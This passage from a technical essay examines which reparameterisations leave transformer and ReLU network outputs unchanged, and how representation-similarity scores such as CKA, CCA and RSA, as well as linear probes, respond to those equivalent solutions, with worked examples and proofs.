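Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, gets a much smaller group because he leaves the gains in place. The matrix Gᵀ diag(γ) G then has to stay diagonal. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, this allows only reorderings and sign flips. He found no coordinates with matching gains throughout the network in five public models. His restriction matters for tools that refer to single coordinates, such as a list of the most important neurons. The larger group is the right one for comparing representations, since a network whose gains all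 equal 1 is also a valid instance of the same architecture.

Older models such as BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and so removes the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a general rotation does not preserve the outputs of these models, because it moves that direction and LayerNorm then removes the wrong part. Rotations that keep the direction fixed still preserve the outputs once the gains are absorbed into the next weights.

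Sweeney shows that LayerNorm with its gains in place allows only permutations and a single flip of all the signs together. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2 produced an error of 105.8 in its output scores. Permitted changes to seven other models produced errors of at most 0.00013.

Subtracting the averages earlier restores the symmetry under all rotations. Li and Shen build the subtraction into the weights that feed the stream, after which RMSNorm gives the same result as LayerNorm. In the original model, no later layer uses the direction (1, 1, …, 1), provided that every block and the final output apply LayerNorm first. Adding the same constant to every coordinate of a token's vector, with a different constant for each token, would therefore change the distances between tokens but none of the outputs.

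### Attention heads and feed-forward layers

Stretches and shears are possible inside the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Each head computes a query and a key for every token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. For tokens x and y this is xW_Q(yW_K)ᵀ = xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

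(W_QM)(W_KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QMM⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ,

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹. Queries and keys are thus in the same position as word vectors and context vectors in word2vec. The head's values, which carry the information itself, have the same freedom, since the head's output matrix can undo any invertible map.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) also states that general invertible maps are exact symmetries of attention heads but not of the whole hidden stream.

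Most recent language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the maps between queries and keys that leave the outputs unchanged. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. This puts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so M cancels only if it commutes with that rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that M can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the free numbers in M from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encoding does not restrict the maps on the values. Except for special weights that random training would almost never produce, the only other symmetry of attention they find is reordering the heads.

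In the feed-forward layers between attention layers, the activation function determines which changes leave the outputs the same. Many recent models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two sets of activations together neuron by neuron and applies a nonlinear function to only one set, the gate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that we can rescale any neuron in the other set and undo this in the next matrix, as long as the gate stays the same.

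A researcher comparing two language models can face several invariance groups within one block. Stretching the values may leave a model's outputs unchanged, while stretching the residual stream unevenly changes them.

There is some evidence that these maps account for much of the difference between real transformers. If two models differed only by such maps, undoing them would make the weights equal, so averaging the weights wouldn't hurt performance. Li and Shen searched for maps that let the averaged weights perform well. For language models with 160 million parameters, the loss barely rose anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights. A larger image model kept more than 69 percent accuracy along the whole line. But they tuned the maps to get this result, and averaging can also work for models that differ in other ways. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the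 original difference was arbitrary.

### What equal outputs determine about the last layer

So far we have started from a change and checked that the outputs survive. We can also start from two networks with equal outputs and ask how different their representations can be. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this for the last layer of a large family of models, which includes GPT-2, BERT and ordinary classifiers. These models give the label or next token y the probability

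p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Here f(x), a vector of M numbers, is the last-layer representation of the input x, and g(y) is the vector of output weights for the label y. The formula, called a softmax, divides by a sum over all possible labels so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem assumes a *diversity condition*. For any reference label y₀, the differences g(y) − g(y₀) must span all M dimensions, which requires at least M + 1 labels. The representations f(x) must also span all M dimensions. Language models easily have enough labels. For example, GPT-2 has on the order of a thousand dimensions and about 50,000 tokens (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*).

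**Linear identifiability theorem.** If two models with M-dimensional representations f and f′ give the same probabilities for every input and label, and the first satisfies the diversity condition, then there is an invertible matrix A with f(x) = Af′(x) for every x.

The proof is short:

1. Divide the probability of y by the probability of y₀. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
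2. The other model gives the same probabilities, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
3. Choose M labels for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make them the columns of a matrix L. Build L′ from the other model in the same way. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. L is invertible, so f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ doesn't depend on x.
5. The vectors f(x) span all M dimensions, which would be impossible if A were not invertible.

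Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, also state the converse. If such a matrix relates the two representations, and its inverse transpose relates the differences between output weights, the probabilities are equal. The two networks may differ in architecture and depth, as long as they share M and the set of labels. The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities.

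### When the diversity condition fails

Many image classifiers have too few labels for their outputs to determine the representation in the last hidden layer. The one that Godfrey and colleagues used has 512 neurons in that layer and 10 outputs, so the differences between output weight vectors span at most 9 dimensions, leaving at least 503 undetermined. If a vector perpendicular to all those differences is added to the representation, the output probabilities stay the same. The added vector can depend on the input in any way, so in general no matrix relates the original representation to the new one.

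The proof fails at the third step because there are not M linearly independent differences to choose. The first two steps still hold, so equal outputs fix the representation along the directions that the output weights use. Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem in this way. According to *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026), the extended theorem gives the same linear relation on a subspace of the representation and also covers models with different numbers of dimensions.

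### Why the theorem allows more than the architecture does

A can be any matrix in GL(M), even if the last layer follows a ReLU, where only permutations and positive rescalings are guaranteed to work. This is because the theorem applies to arbitrary functions f and g, and doesn't require one network to be a rewritten copy of the other. Earlier layers may compute the second representation differently, as in the example where (a, b) became (a + b, b).

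An architecture can also rule out many of these matrices. A layer that ends in ReLU can't produce negative activations, so it can't produce a rotated representation that contains them. If both models apply RMSNorm just before the output, and we count its gains as part of g, then all the vectors f(x) and f′(x) have length √M, and A must preserve that length for every input. If the inputs are varied enough, only rotations and reflections do so, which excludes the arbitrary stretches that the outputs alone would allow.

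Nobody has proved an equally general theorem for earlier layers. The existing proof requires the representation to enter the probabilities through a dot product, whereas an earlier layer affects them through further nonlinear steps. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the outputs are fully determined and the later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then the representations from two training runs match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²).

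Nelson and colleagues call this condition mild but hard to test. I think it is quite strong for this purpose. If we stretch a hidden layer by a factor of 10 and let the next layer undo it, the later layers shrink some distances tenfold, so L has to be large. The theorem excludes arbitrary stretches by assuming that the later layers don't compensate for them.

| Where the activations come from | Maps that leave every output the same | What blocks the others |
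|---|---|---|
| Between two linear layers | GL(d) | Nothing |
| After ReLU or leaky ReLU | Permutations and positive rescaling of single neurons | The bend at zero |
| After tanh | Permutations and sign flips | The curve of the function |
| After GELU | Permutations | The curve of the function |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | O(d) and one positive scale factor | Division by each vector's length |
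| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Members of O(d) that keep (1, …, 1) on its own line, one positive scale factor, and shifts along that line | The same division, and subtraction of the average |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | GL(d) in each head, with opposite maps for queries and keys | Nothing |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | Rotation and rescaling of each coordinate pair | Rotations that depend on position |
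| Values | GL(d) in each head | Nothing |
| Last layer before a softmax, diversity condition met | At most GL(d) | The architecture, in some cases |

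## Is CKA affected by the choice among equivalent solutions?

CKA stays the same when we rotate a layer's activations or multiply them all by one number, but it usually changes when we stretch them unevenly. After a ReLU, we can stretch individual neurons' activations without changing any output of the network, so CKA between two functionally identical layers can fall far below 1. In the residual stream of most current language models, however, an uneven stretch does change the outputs, so a similarity score should change too.

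### How the scores work

Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two layers on the same n inputs, after subtracting each column's average. The layers have d₁ and d₂ neurons, with d₁ ≤ d₂. We write ‖M‖ for the size of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Linear CKA, the usual version, compares the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Row i, column j of XXᵀ holds the dot product of the first layer's activations for inputs i and j. We treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Kornblith and colleagues use the fact that the dot product of the lists equals ‖YᵀX‖², which gives

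CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

RSA follows the same two steps. In the version that *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes, the tables hold squared distances between inputs, and the score is the rank correlation between the tables.

CCA first *whitens* X, replacing it with Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), whose columns are uncorrelated and have length 1. It does the same for Y. The canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the singular values of Q_YᵀQ_X, which are the factors by which this matrix stretches its main directions. A common score is the average of their squares.

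SVCCA and PWCCA are variants of CCA designed to be less sensitive to noise. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance. PWCCA keeps every direction but takes a weighted average of the correlations. The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute dot products between the i-th mix of X's neurons and each neuron in X.

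Regression R² is the share of X's variance that a linear map of Y can predict. Squared Procrustes distance uses ‖M‖∗, the sum of M's singular values. The table adds Procrustes and RSA to an earlier table by Kornblith and colleagues.

| Score | Formula | Ignores rotations | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores every invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Yes | Yes | No |
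| CCA | ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / d₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | CCA on the main directions | Yes | Yes | Only if the same directions remain |
| PWCCA | Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ | For Y only | Yes | For Y only |
| Regression R² | ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖² | Yes | Yes | For Y only |
| Procrustes | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ | Yes | Only if we first give X and Y the same size | No |
| RSA | Rank correlation of distance tables | Yes | Yes | No |

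If Y is X after an invertible linear map, every canonical correlation is 1, so PWCCA, which is a weighted average of these correlations, is also 1 whatever the weights are. A layer and its stretched copy therefore get a perfect PWCCA score, but stretching the layer can still change its score against a third layer.

The entry for RSA also depends on the distance. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 minus the correlation between two activation patterns and describes RSA as invariant to rotations. With this distance, RSA isn't invariant to every rotation, because the correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the neurons. For example, the patterns (2, 1) and (1, 2) have correlation −1. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 2.12) and (−0.71, 2.12), which have correlation 1.

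### Why CKA ignores rotations but not stretches

Suppose we replace X by cXQ, where c is a positive number and Q is orthogonal. The table becomes

(cXQ)(cXQ)ᵀ = c²XQQᵀXᵀ = c²XXᵀ.

Every entry grows by the same factor, which doesn't affect a cosine, so CKA stays the same.

For a general invertible matrix A, the table becomes XAAᵀXᵀ. As *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) explains in its version of this proof, AAᵀ sits between X and Xᵀ and generally doesn't cancel. Because CKA is a cosine, it equals 1 for X and XA only if one table is a multiple of the other. When no neuron is a weighted sum of the others, this happens exactly when AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity, which means A is a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling. Every other invertible map gives a score below 1.

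Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite CKA in a form that shows how it differs from CCA. Let uᵢ be the main directions of variation of X across the inputs, each with length 1, and let λᵢ be proportional to the variance along them. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / d₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

Both scores add up the same squared overlaps, but CKA weights each one by the variances of the two directions. A stretch changes these variances and therefore the weights.

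### One stretched neuron

A ReLU layer with two neurons might have activations (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0) on four inputs. Subtracting each neuron's average gives (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The dot products of the first centered vector with all four are 2, 0, 0 and −2.

Now we triple the first neuron's incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by 3. The outputs stay the same, but the first input's dot products become 10, 8, −8 and −10. Its dot product with the second input was 0 before the change and is now 8, close to the 10 that each has with itself. Between the old and new layers, CKA is 0.78, RSA with rank correlation is 0.87, and CCA is still 1.

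The general case is a layer with d uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, one of which we stretch by a factor t. If we choose units so that XᵀX = I, the stretched layer is Y = XD, where D is diagonal with entries t, 1, …, 1. Then:

1. YᵀX = D, so ‖YᵀX‖² = t² + d − 1.
2. ‖XᵀX‖ = √d.
3. YᵀY = D², so ‖YᵀY‖ = √(t⁴ + d − 1).

This gives

CKA = (t² + d − 1) / (√d · √(t⁴ + d − 1)),

which tends to 1/√d as t grows.

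| Stretch t | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A wide layer needs a larger stretch before CKA falls, because one neuron has to gain enough variance to outweigh all the others. But CKA can then fall further than in a narrow layer, since the new table reflects little besides that neuron. Procrustes reacts less sharply. With both representations scaled to size 1, d = 100 and t = 10, the Procrustes match ‖XᵀY‖∗ is 0.77, while CKA is 0.20. In this example CKA weights a direction by its variance and Procrustes by its standard deviation, so one strong direction dominates Procrustes less. This may also be why Procrustes reacted earlier than CKA when Ding and colleagues deleted weak directions from BERT.

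Small stretches barely change CKA. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget selected training data, justifies CKA with a lemma showing that if a stretch changes each coordinate by at most a small fraction ε, CKA between the original and stretched versions differs from 1 by at most a multiple of ε. This is reassuring only if separate training runs differ by small stretches, which the lemma doesn't address.

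### Random stretches in trained networks

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) measured the effect on three published image classifiers, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. The study multiplied each neuron by a random factor between 0 and 2 and compensated in the following weights. It did this 50 times per network and compared the last hidden layer before and after the rescaling on 25,000 images.

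| Score between a network and its rescaled copy | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| RSA | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes distance, as a share of its largest possible value | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

None of these scores showed the two networks to be identical, although their outputs were the same apart from rounding. CKA fell less than the stretching example suggests. For many uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the same formula with random factors between 0 and 2 gives about 0.75. The scores here are probably higher because neurons in trained networks are correlated. If many neurons share a strong direction of variation, their random factors average out, and the direction keeps roughly its original share of the variance.

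For comparison, Armenta found CKA between 0.36 and 0.54 for pairs of different architectures, and between 0.01 and 0.06 for a trained network and an untrained one. Random rescaling of this size therefore couldn't make two copies of one network look as different as two architectures. But it could easily produce the difference between a score of 0.92 and one of 0.97, so a researcher who interprets such a difference needs to rule out rescaling as the cause. The scores after rescaling also depend on how Armenta drew the factors. Factors closer to 1 would have changed the scores less, and a few very large ones could have lowered CKA much further.

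### How far CKA can move

Random stretches show how much CKA typically changes between equivalent solutions. We can also derive the lowest and highest CKA that these solutions allow, using only the definitions above.

Suppose first that every map in GL(d) preserves the network's function, as it does between two linear layers. Take one layer with at least two neurons, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, and make two functionally identical copies of it. We can choose the coordinates of each copy so that its neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If we then stretch the first neuron of one copy by t and the second neuron of the other copy by t, the score is

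CKA = (2t² + d − 2) / (t⁴ + d − 1).

This equals 1 at t = 1 and falls continuously towards 0 as t grows. **CKA between two functionally identical layers can therefore take any value above 0 and up to 1.** For example, with d = 2, a stretch of 3 in each copy gives a CKA of 0.22.

If one copy has to keep its original coordinates, the score can't fall as far. Its lower limit is λ_min / √Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions and λ_min is the smallest of them. When the variances are all equal, this limit is 1/√d, as in the stretching example. Trained layers usually have some directions with very little variance, so in practice this limit is also close to 0.

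For two different layers, CKA can be at most ρ₁², the square of the largest canonical correlation. We can write the two tables as Q_X K Q_Xᵀ and Q_Y L Q_Yᵀ. Changing the layers' coordinates changes K and L but not M = Q_XᵀQ_Y. The numerator of CKA is the dot product of K and MLMᵀ, which is at most ‖K‖ ‖MLMᵀ‖. Since M stretches no direction by more than ρ₁, this is at most ρ₁² ‖K‖ ‖L‖, and dividing by the denominator, ‖K‖ ‖L‖, gives the limit. CKA approaches this limit as we stretch each layer along its direction in the most correlated pair. For example, if both layers encode the brightness of an image and the two encodings have correlation 0.99, some choice of coordinates gives a CKA close to 0.98, even if the layers have nothing else in common. Other choices bring the score as close to 0 as we like.

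A ReLU layer allows fewer changes, but the range of CKA can be almost as wide. Once each neuron's average is subtracted, the table of a rescaled layer is a sum of one table per neuron, with positive weights. The cosine between two neurons' tables is their squared correlation r², so the cosine between two such sums can't be lower than the smallest r² for any pair of neurons. We can approach this limit by scaling up one neuron of that pair in the first copy and the other in the second. A wide layer almost always contains two nearly uncorrelated neurons, so rescaling alone can bring CKA close to 0.

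Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, describe these weighted sums as a cone and show that duplicating neurons also moves a network's table within it. Making M copies of a neuron has the same effect on the table as stretching that neuron by √M, so a GELU layer with spare neurons has the same freedom. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) formalizes these ranges. It defines the set of scores a network can reach against a fixed reference table by rescaling, duplicating and adding neurons, as well as the spread of that set.

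Equivalent solutions can change CKA in other ways too. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers started with two identical representations and moved a single input's activations far away in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, but the classes stayed just as easy to separate. The fall follows from CKA's formula, because the distant point accounts for most of the variance. With 1,000 inputs and 100 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, moving a typical input very far away lowers CKA to about 0.01. The same researchers also changed several layers of a network to give CKA values they had chosen in advance, and the network's behaviour hardly changed.

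### Which layers CKA suits

We can now compare the invariance group of each score with the changes that each kind of layer allows.

| Activations | CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Between linear layers | Too strict | Fits |
| Last layer before a softmax | Too strict, unless the architecture rules out uneven stretches | Fits if it doesn't |
| After ReLU | Too strict for rescaled neurons | Ignores rescaling, but also much else |
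| Values in an attention head | Too strict | Fits |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Fits closely | Too lenient |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Fits closely after one correction | Too lenient |

CKA best matches the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm. It doesn't change under the rotations, reflections and overall rescaling that preserve the network's function, and it does change under uneven stretches, which alter that function. Karasan's experiment on language models supports this match, although he didn't test CKA itself. The changes of coordinates that flipped many decisions in his original method left rotation-invariant scores numerically unchanged, and those scores distinguished useful texts from useless ones about as well as the original method did.

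CKA ignores any vector added equally to every token's stream, because it subtracts each column's average. But adding such a vector changes the output of RMSNorm, so two models could have a CKA of 1 even though their streams differ in a way that affects their outputs.

With LayerNorm, adding a different constant to each token's vector leaves the outputs the same but changes CKA. Subtracting the mean of each token's coordinates before computing CKA fixes this. LayerNorm does the same subtraction, so the correction discards nothing that later layers use.

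CKA can be too strict in the last layer before a softmax, because equal outputs determine the representation at best up to an invertible map. CKA has the right invariance if the model applies RMSNorm just before the output and we treat the gains as part of the output weights. For sufficiently varied inputs, representations that give equal outputs then differ only by rotations and reflections, which CKA ignores.

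After a ReLU, CKA changes when neurons are rescaled in ways that leave the network's function unchanged. It is also invariant to rotations, which mix neurons in ways that reordering and rescaling can't. Invariance to rotations is a fault when comparing what single neurons do, but not when comparing what a linear layer could compute from the activations.

Some equivalent solutions aren't related by any linear map. In the four-neuron code for directions on a circle, which Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth use as an example, rotating all the preferred directions by 45 degrees doesn't change any decoded direction. But CKA between the original and rotated codes is only 0.82 when measured on four directions 90 degrees apart.

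### Why not ignore every invertible map?

Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score that ignores rotations, reflections and stretches of single neurons must ignore every map in GL(d), the group of invertible linear maps. The singular value decomposition factors every invertible matrix into a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch of single coordinates, followed by another rotation or reflection, so a score that ignores each of these steps ignores the whole map.

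Scores with that much invariance stop working when a layer is wide.

**Theorem (Kornblith and colleagues).** Let X and Y be n × p matrices of rank n, and let s be a score that doesn't change when we apply an invertible linear map to its first argument. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

To prove this, we add p − n rows to X to make an invertible p × p matrix X′, and do the same with Y to get Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation give XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

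A layer's activation matrix can have rank n, the number of inputs, only if the layer has at least n neurons. At that rank, the score can't distinguish a trained layer from random numbers. Subtracting the column averages lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1, so for the scores in this section the problem starts with n − 1 neurons. Collecting enough inputs to avoid it isn't always possible, because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are images in the training set.

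CCA becomes unreliable well before that point. For two unrelated layers with random activations, the average squared correlation is about d₂/(n − 1), or roughly 0.5 for 500 neurons and 1,000 inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA's chance level also grows with width relative to the number of inputs. But CKA doesn't give every pair of wide layers the same score, because it still depends on the distances between inputs.

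Mutual information, which measures how much one representation reveals about another, is unaffected by even more changes, including every reversible nonlinear one. In a controlled test, *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) applied a reversible linear map that didn't preserve distances. Linear CKA fell to 0.81, while mutual information stayed at its maximum of 1. That score is right for testing whether information has been lost. But Kornblith and colleagues object that in a network whose layers are all reversible, every pair of layers has the same mutual information, so it can't show which layers are alike.

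There is also some evidence that CCA-type scores miss differences that matter in practice. Ding and colleagues tested whether larger distances between representations corresponded to larger differences in probe accuracy. On both of their language tasks, PWCCA tracked these differences less closely than CKA and Procrustes did.

Wu and colleagues tested how well similarity scores separate 35 vision models into families with the same architecture and training method. They divided the gap between the average score within families and the average score across families by the typical spread within those two groups of scores. RSA reached 3.95 and CKA 3.91, and both separated the families better than a score based on unrestricted linear prediction. But an architecture may favour particular coordinates in every training run, and a strict score could then separate families partly by coordinates that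 have no effect on the outputs. This possibility weakens the result as evidence against lenient scores.

### Whitening and its cost

Whitening removes the effect of arbitrary stretches when a layer has fewer neurons than inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a score is unchanged by rotations and reflections, calculating it on the whitened activations Q_X and Q_Y makes it unchanged by every map in GL(d). This is because whitening X and whitening XA give two sets of uncorrelated columns of length 1 that span the same space. Two such sets can differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the stretching example, CKA on the whitened activations is 1 for every t. For layers of equal width, CKA after whitening is the same as CCA.

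Apart from subtracting averages, whitening imposes the same constraint, VVᵀ = I, that Carrington and colleagues imposed on word embeddings. Both have the drawback of giving weak directions as much weight as strong ones. Suppose two layers share 10 directions of variance 1, and each also has 90 directions of unrelated noise with variance 0.01. Their CKA is 0.999 before whitening and 0.10 after, because the noise then makes up 90 percent of each layer's variance.

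We can't tell from the activations alone whether 0.999 or 0.10 is the better answer, because that depends on how later layers use the weak directions. If they don't use them, whitening has hidden a close match. But if they multiply them by 100 and the network's decisions depend on the result, CKA has missed almost everything that differs.

SVCCA deletes weak directions to avoid amplifying them, but which directions it deletes depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. If we multiply the first neuron by 10 in one copy of the network and the second by 10 in another, and compensate in the next layer, both copies still compute the same function. In each copy, the scaled neuron has 99.01 percent of the layer's variance, so a 99 percent threshold removes the other neuron. SVCCA then compares two uncorrelated neurons and gives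 0. CKA gives 0.02 and CCA gives 1.

Another compromise is canonical ridge, which replaces each variance λ in the CKA formula with λ/(λ + κ). Directions with variance far above κ get nearly equal weight, and those with variance far below it get little. Setting κ to 0 gives CCA for layers of equal width, and the score approaches CKA as κ grows. But the score depends heavily on κ. In the example with 10 shared directions, it is 0.30 for κ = 0.01 and 0.92 for κ = 0.1. Kornblith and colleagues argue against the method partly because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the meaning of similarity more ambiguous.

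For ReLU layers, a smaller correction is enough to remove the effect of rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi merge duplicate neurons, scale each remaining neuron's activations to length 1, and average the neurons' tables. Unlike whitening, this keeps correlated neurons correlated. The correction isn't suitable for a residual stream, because scaling each coordinate to length 1 gives a different result after a rotation. It also gives a rarely active neuron the same weight as any other. Their alternative weights each neuron by the size of its activations times the size of its outgoing weights. Rescaling doesn't change this product, and a neuron with little effect on the next layer gets little weight.

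## Is linear probe accuracy affected by the choice among equivalent solutions?

An ideal linear probe, fitted without a penalty on plenty of examples, has the same accuracy after any invertible linear map of the activations. Real probes often have a weight penalty, limited training time or too few examples. Each of these can make accuracy depend on the coordinates of the activations, so two networks that compute the same function can get different probe scores.

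### Why an ideal probe is invariant

A linear probe gives an input the score xw + b, where x is the input's row in the representation matrix X, w is a column of d weights and b is an intercept. For a yes-or-no question, the sign of the score is the answer. If we replace X with XA for an invertible matrix A, the probe with weights A⁻¹w gives

(xA)(A⁻¹w) + b = xw + b.

This holds for every input, including those outside the training set, so linear probes on X and XA can represent the same classifiers. If the training loss depends only on the scores and one classifier is best, fitting either probe gives that classifier and the same test accuracy. Similarly, the intercept can cancel the effect of adding the same vector to every row.

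The same cancellation left word2vec's objective unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe how the weights change as a result, in the opposite way to the activations. For example, tripling a neuron's activations divides its probe weight by 3.

If two models have equal outputs and the diversity condition holds, their representations at the last layer before the softmax are related by an invertible map, so ideal probes on them must be equally accurate. Nearly equal outputs don't guarantee this. Nielsen and colleagues trained models to copy another model's outputs, and some matched those outputs closely but lost concepts that probes could read from the original.

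### What a weight penalty changes

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the squared error. On the transformed activations it minimises ‖y − XAv‖² + λ‖v‖², where y holds the labels. Substituting w = Av turns this into

‖y − Xw‖² + λwᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹w.

Fitting a ridge probe to XA is the same as fitting one to X with a penalty that depends on A. A rotation leaves the penalty unchanged because AAᵀ = I. Multiplying all activations by c divides the penalty by c². Stretching some directions more than others lowers the relative penalty on those directions.

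With a single centered feature of variance σ² and n examples, the penalty shrinks the fitted coefficient to a fraction nσ²/(nσ² + λ) of its unpenalised size. For n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and λ = 1, that is 99.9 percent. If we shrink the feature by a factor of 100, its variance falls to 0.0001 and the fitted signal keeps only about 9 percent of its size. (Some software averages the squared error over the examples instead of adding it up. The same λ = 1 is then 1,000 times stronger, and the two figures become 50 percent and 0.01 percent.)

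A weaker signal lowers accuracy only when another contribution to the score can change its sign. Otherwise the predictions stay the same, because 9 percent of a positive score is still positive. Suppose a ReLU layer has two neurons that each output 0 or 2 on 1,000 inputs, half of which have the answer "yes". Neuron 1 outputs 2 exactly when the answer is "yes". Neuron 2 matches the answer 80 percent of the time, with its errors split evenly between the two answers. If we label the answers +1 and −1, a ridge probe with λ = 1 gives the neurons weights of 0.998 and 0.001 and gets every answer right.

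Now we divide neuron 1's activations by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In the original units, the probe's weights become 0.06 and 0.56. Neuron 2 now determines the sign of the score, and accuracy falls to 80 percent. The drop happens suddenly, once neuron 1's activations have shrunk by a factor of about 33. If one answer is much more common, the intercept can similarly override a weak signal, because it biases the probe toward the common answer.

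Lowering λ to 0.01 restores perfect accuracy in this example, so researchers should choose λ separately for each network. But a single λ can't correct for every uneven scaling of the neurons. If a layer also contains many noisy features, a λ small enough for the shrunken neuron may be too small to prevent overfitting to the noise.

A fixed λ also distorts comparisons between layers. Yao and colleagues note that the vectors in a transformer's residual stream grow longer from layer to layer. If they grow tenfold, the effective penalty falls a hundredfold, so part of a rise in probe accuracy with depth could come from the weaker penalty.

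Differences in probe accuracy between models can be misleading. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) trained penalised probes for 27 concepts, such as male versus female, on final-layer activations. Average accuracy was above 99 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, but for Gemma-2-9b it was 50 percent, the same as guessing, on 25 of the 27 concepts. They think the likely cause was uncentered activations combined with the scaling in Gemma's RMSNorm, and they excluded Gemma from their conclusions about probes. Centering wouldn't change the predictions of an exactly fitted probe with an unpenalised intercept, so this explanation also requires a penalty on the intercept or a solver that stopped too soon.

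### Early stopping and too few examples

Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. Gradient descent changes the weights on XA by a multiple of AᵀXᵀr, where r is the vector of current errors. In the original coordinates this change is AAᵀXᵀr, so the probe is fitted faster along directions that A enlarges and more slowly along those it shrinks. With one centered feature of variance 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and half the mean squared error as the loss, the coefficient reaches more than 99.99 percent of its final value after 100 steps. If the feature is 100 times smaller, the coefficient reaches only 0.1 percent of its final value in the same number of steps.

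When a layer has more coordinates than there are training examples, many sets of weights can fit the labels perfectly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which depends on the coordinates. Gradient descent on a squared-error loss finds the same set when it starts from zero.

Suppose a probe without an intercept has one training input, (1, 1), with label 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0.5, 0.5), which give a new input (−1, 2) a score of 0.5. If we triple the first coordinate, the training input becomes (3, 1), the smallest weights become (0.3, 0.1), and the new input becomes (−3, 2) with a score of −0.7. The predicted class flips even though the original and rescaled inputs contain the same information.

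Unlike CCA, a probe can still be informative when a layer has this many neurons, because its accuracy on held-out inputs depends on which of the perfect fits we choose. But that accuracy then partly measures the geometry of the layer's activations.

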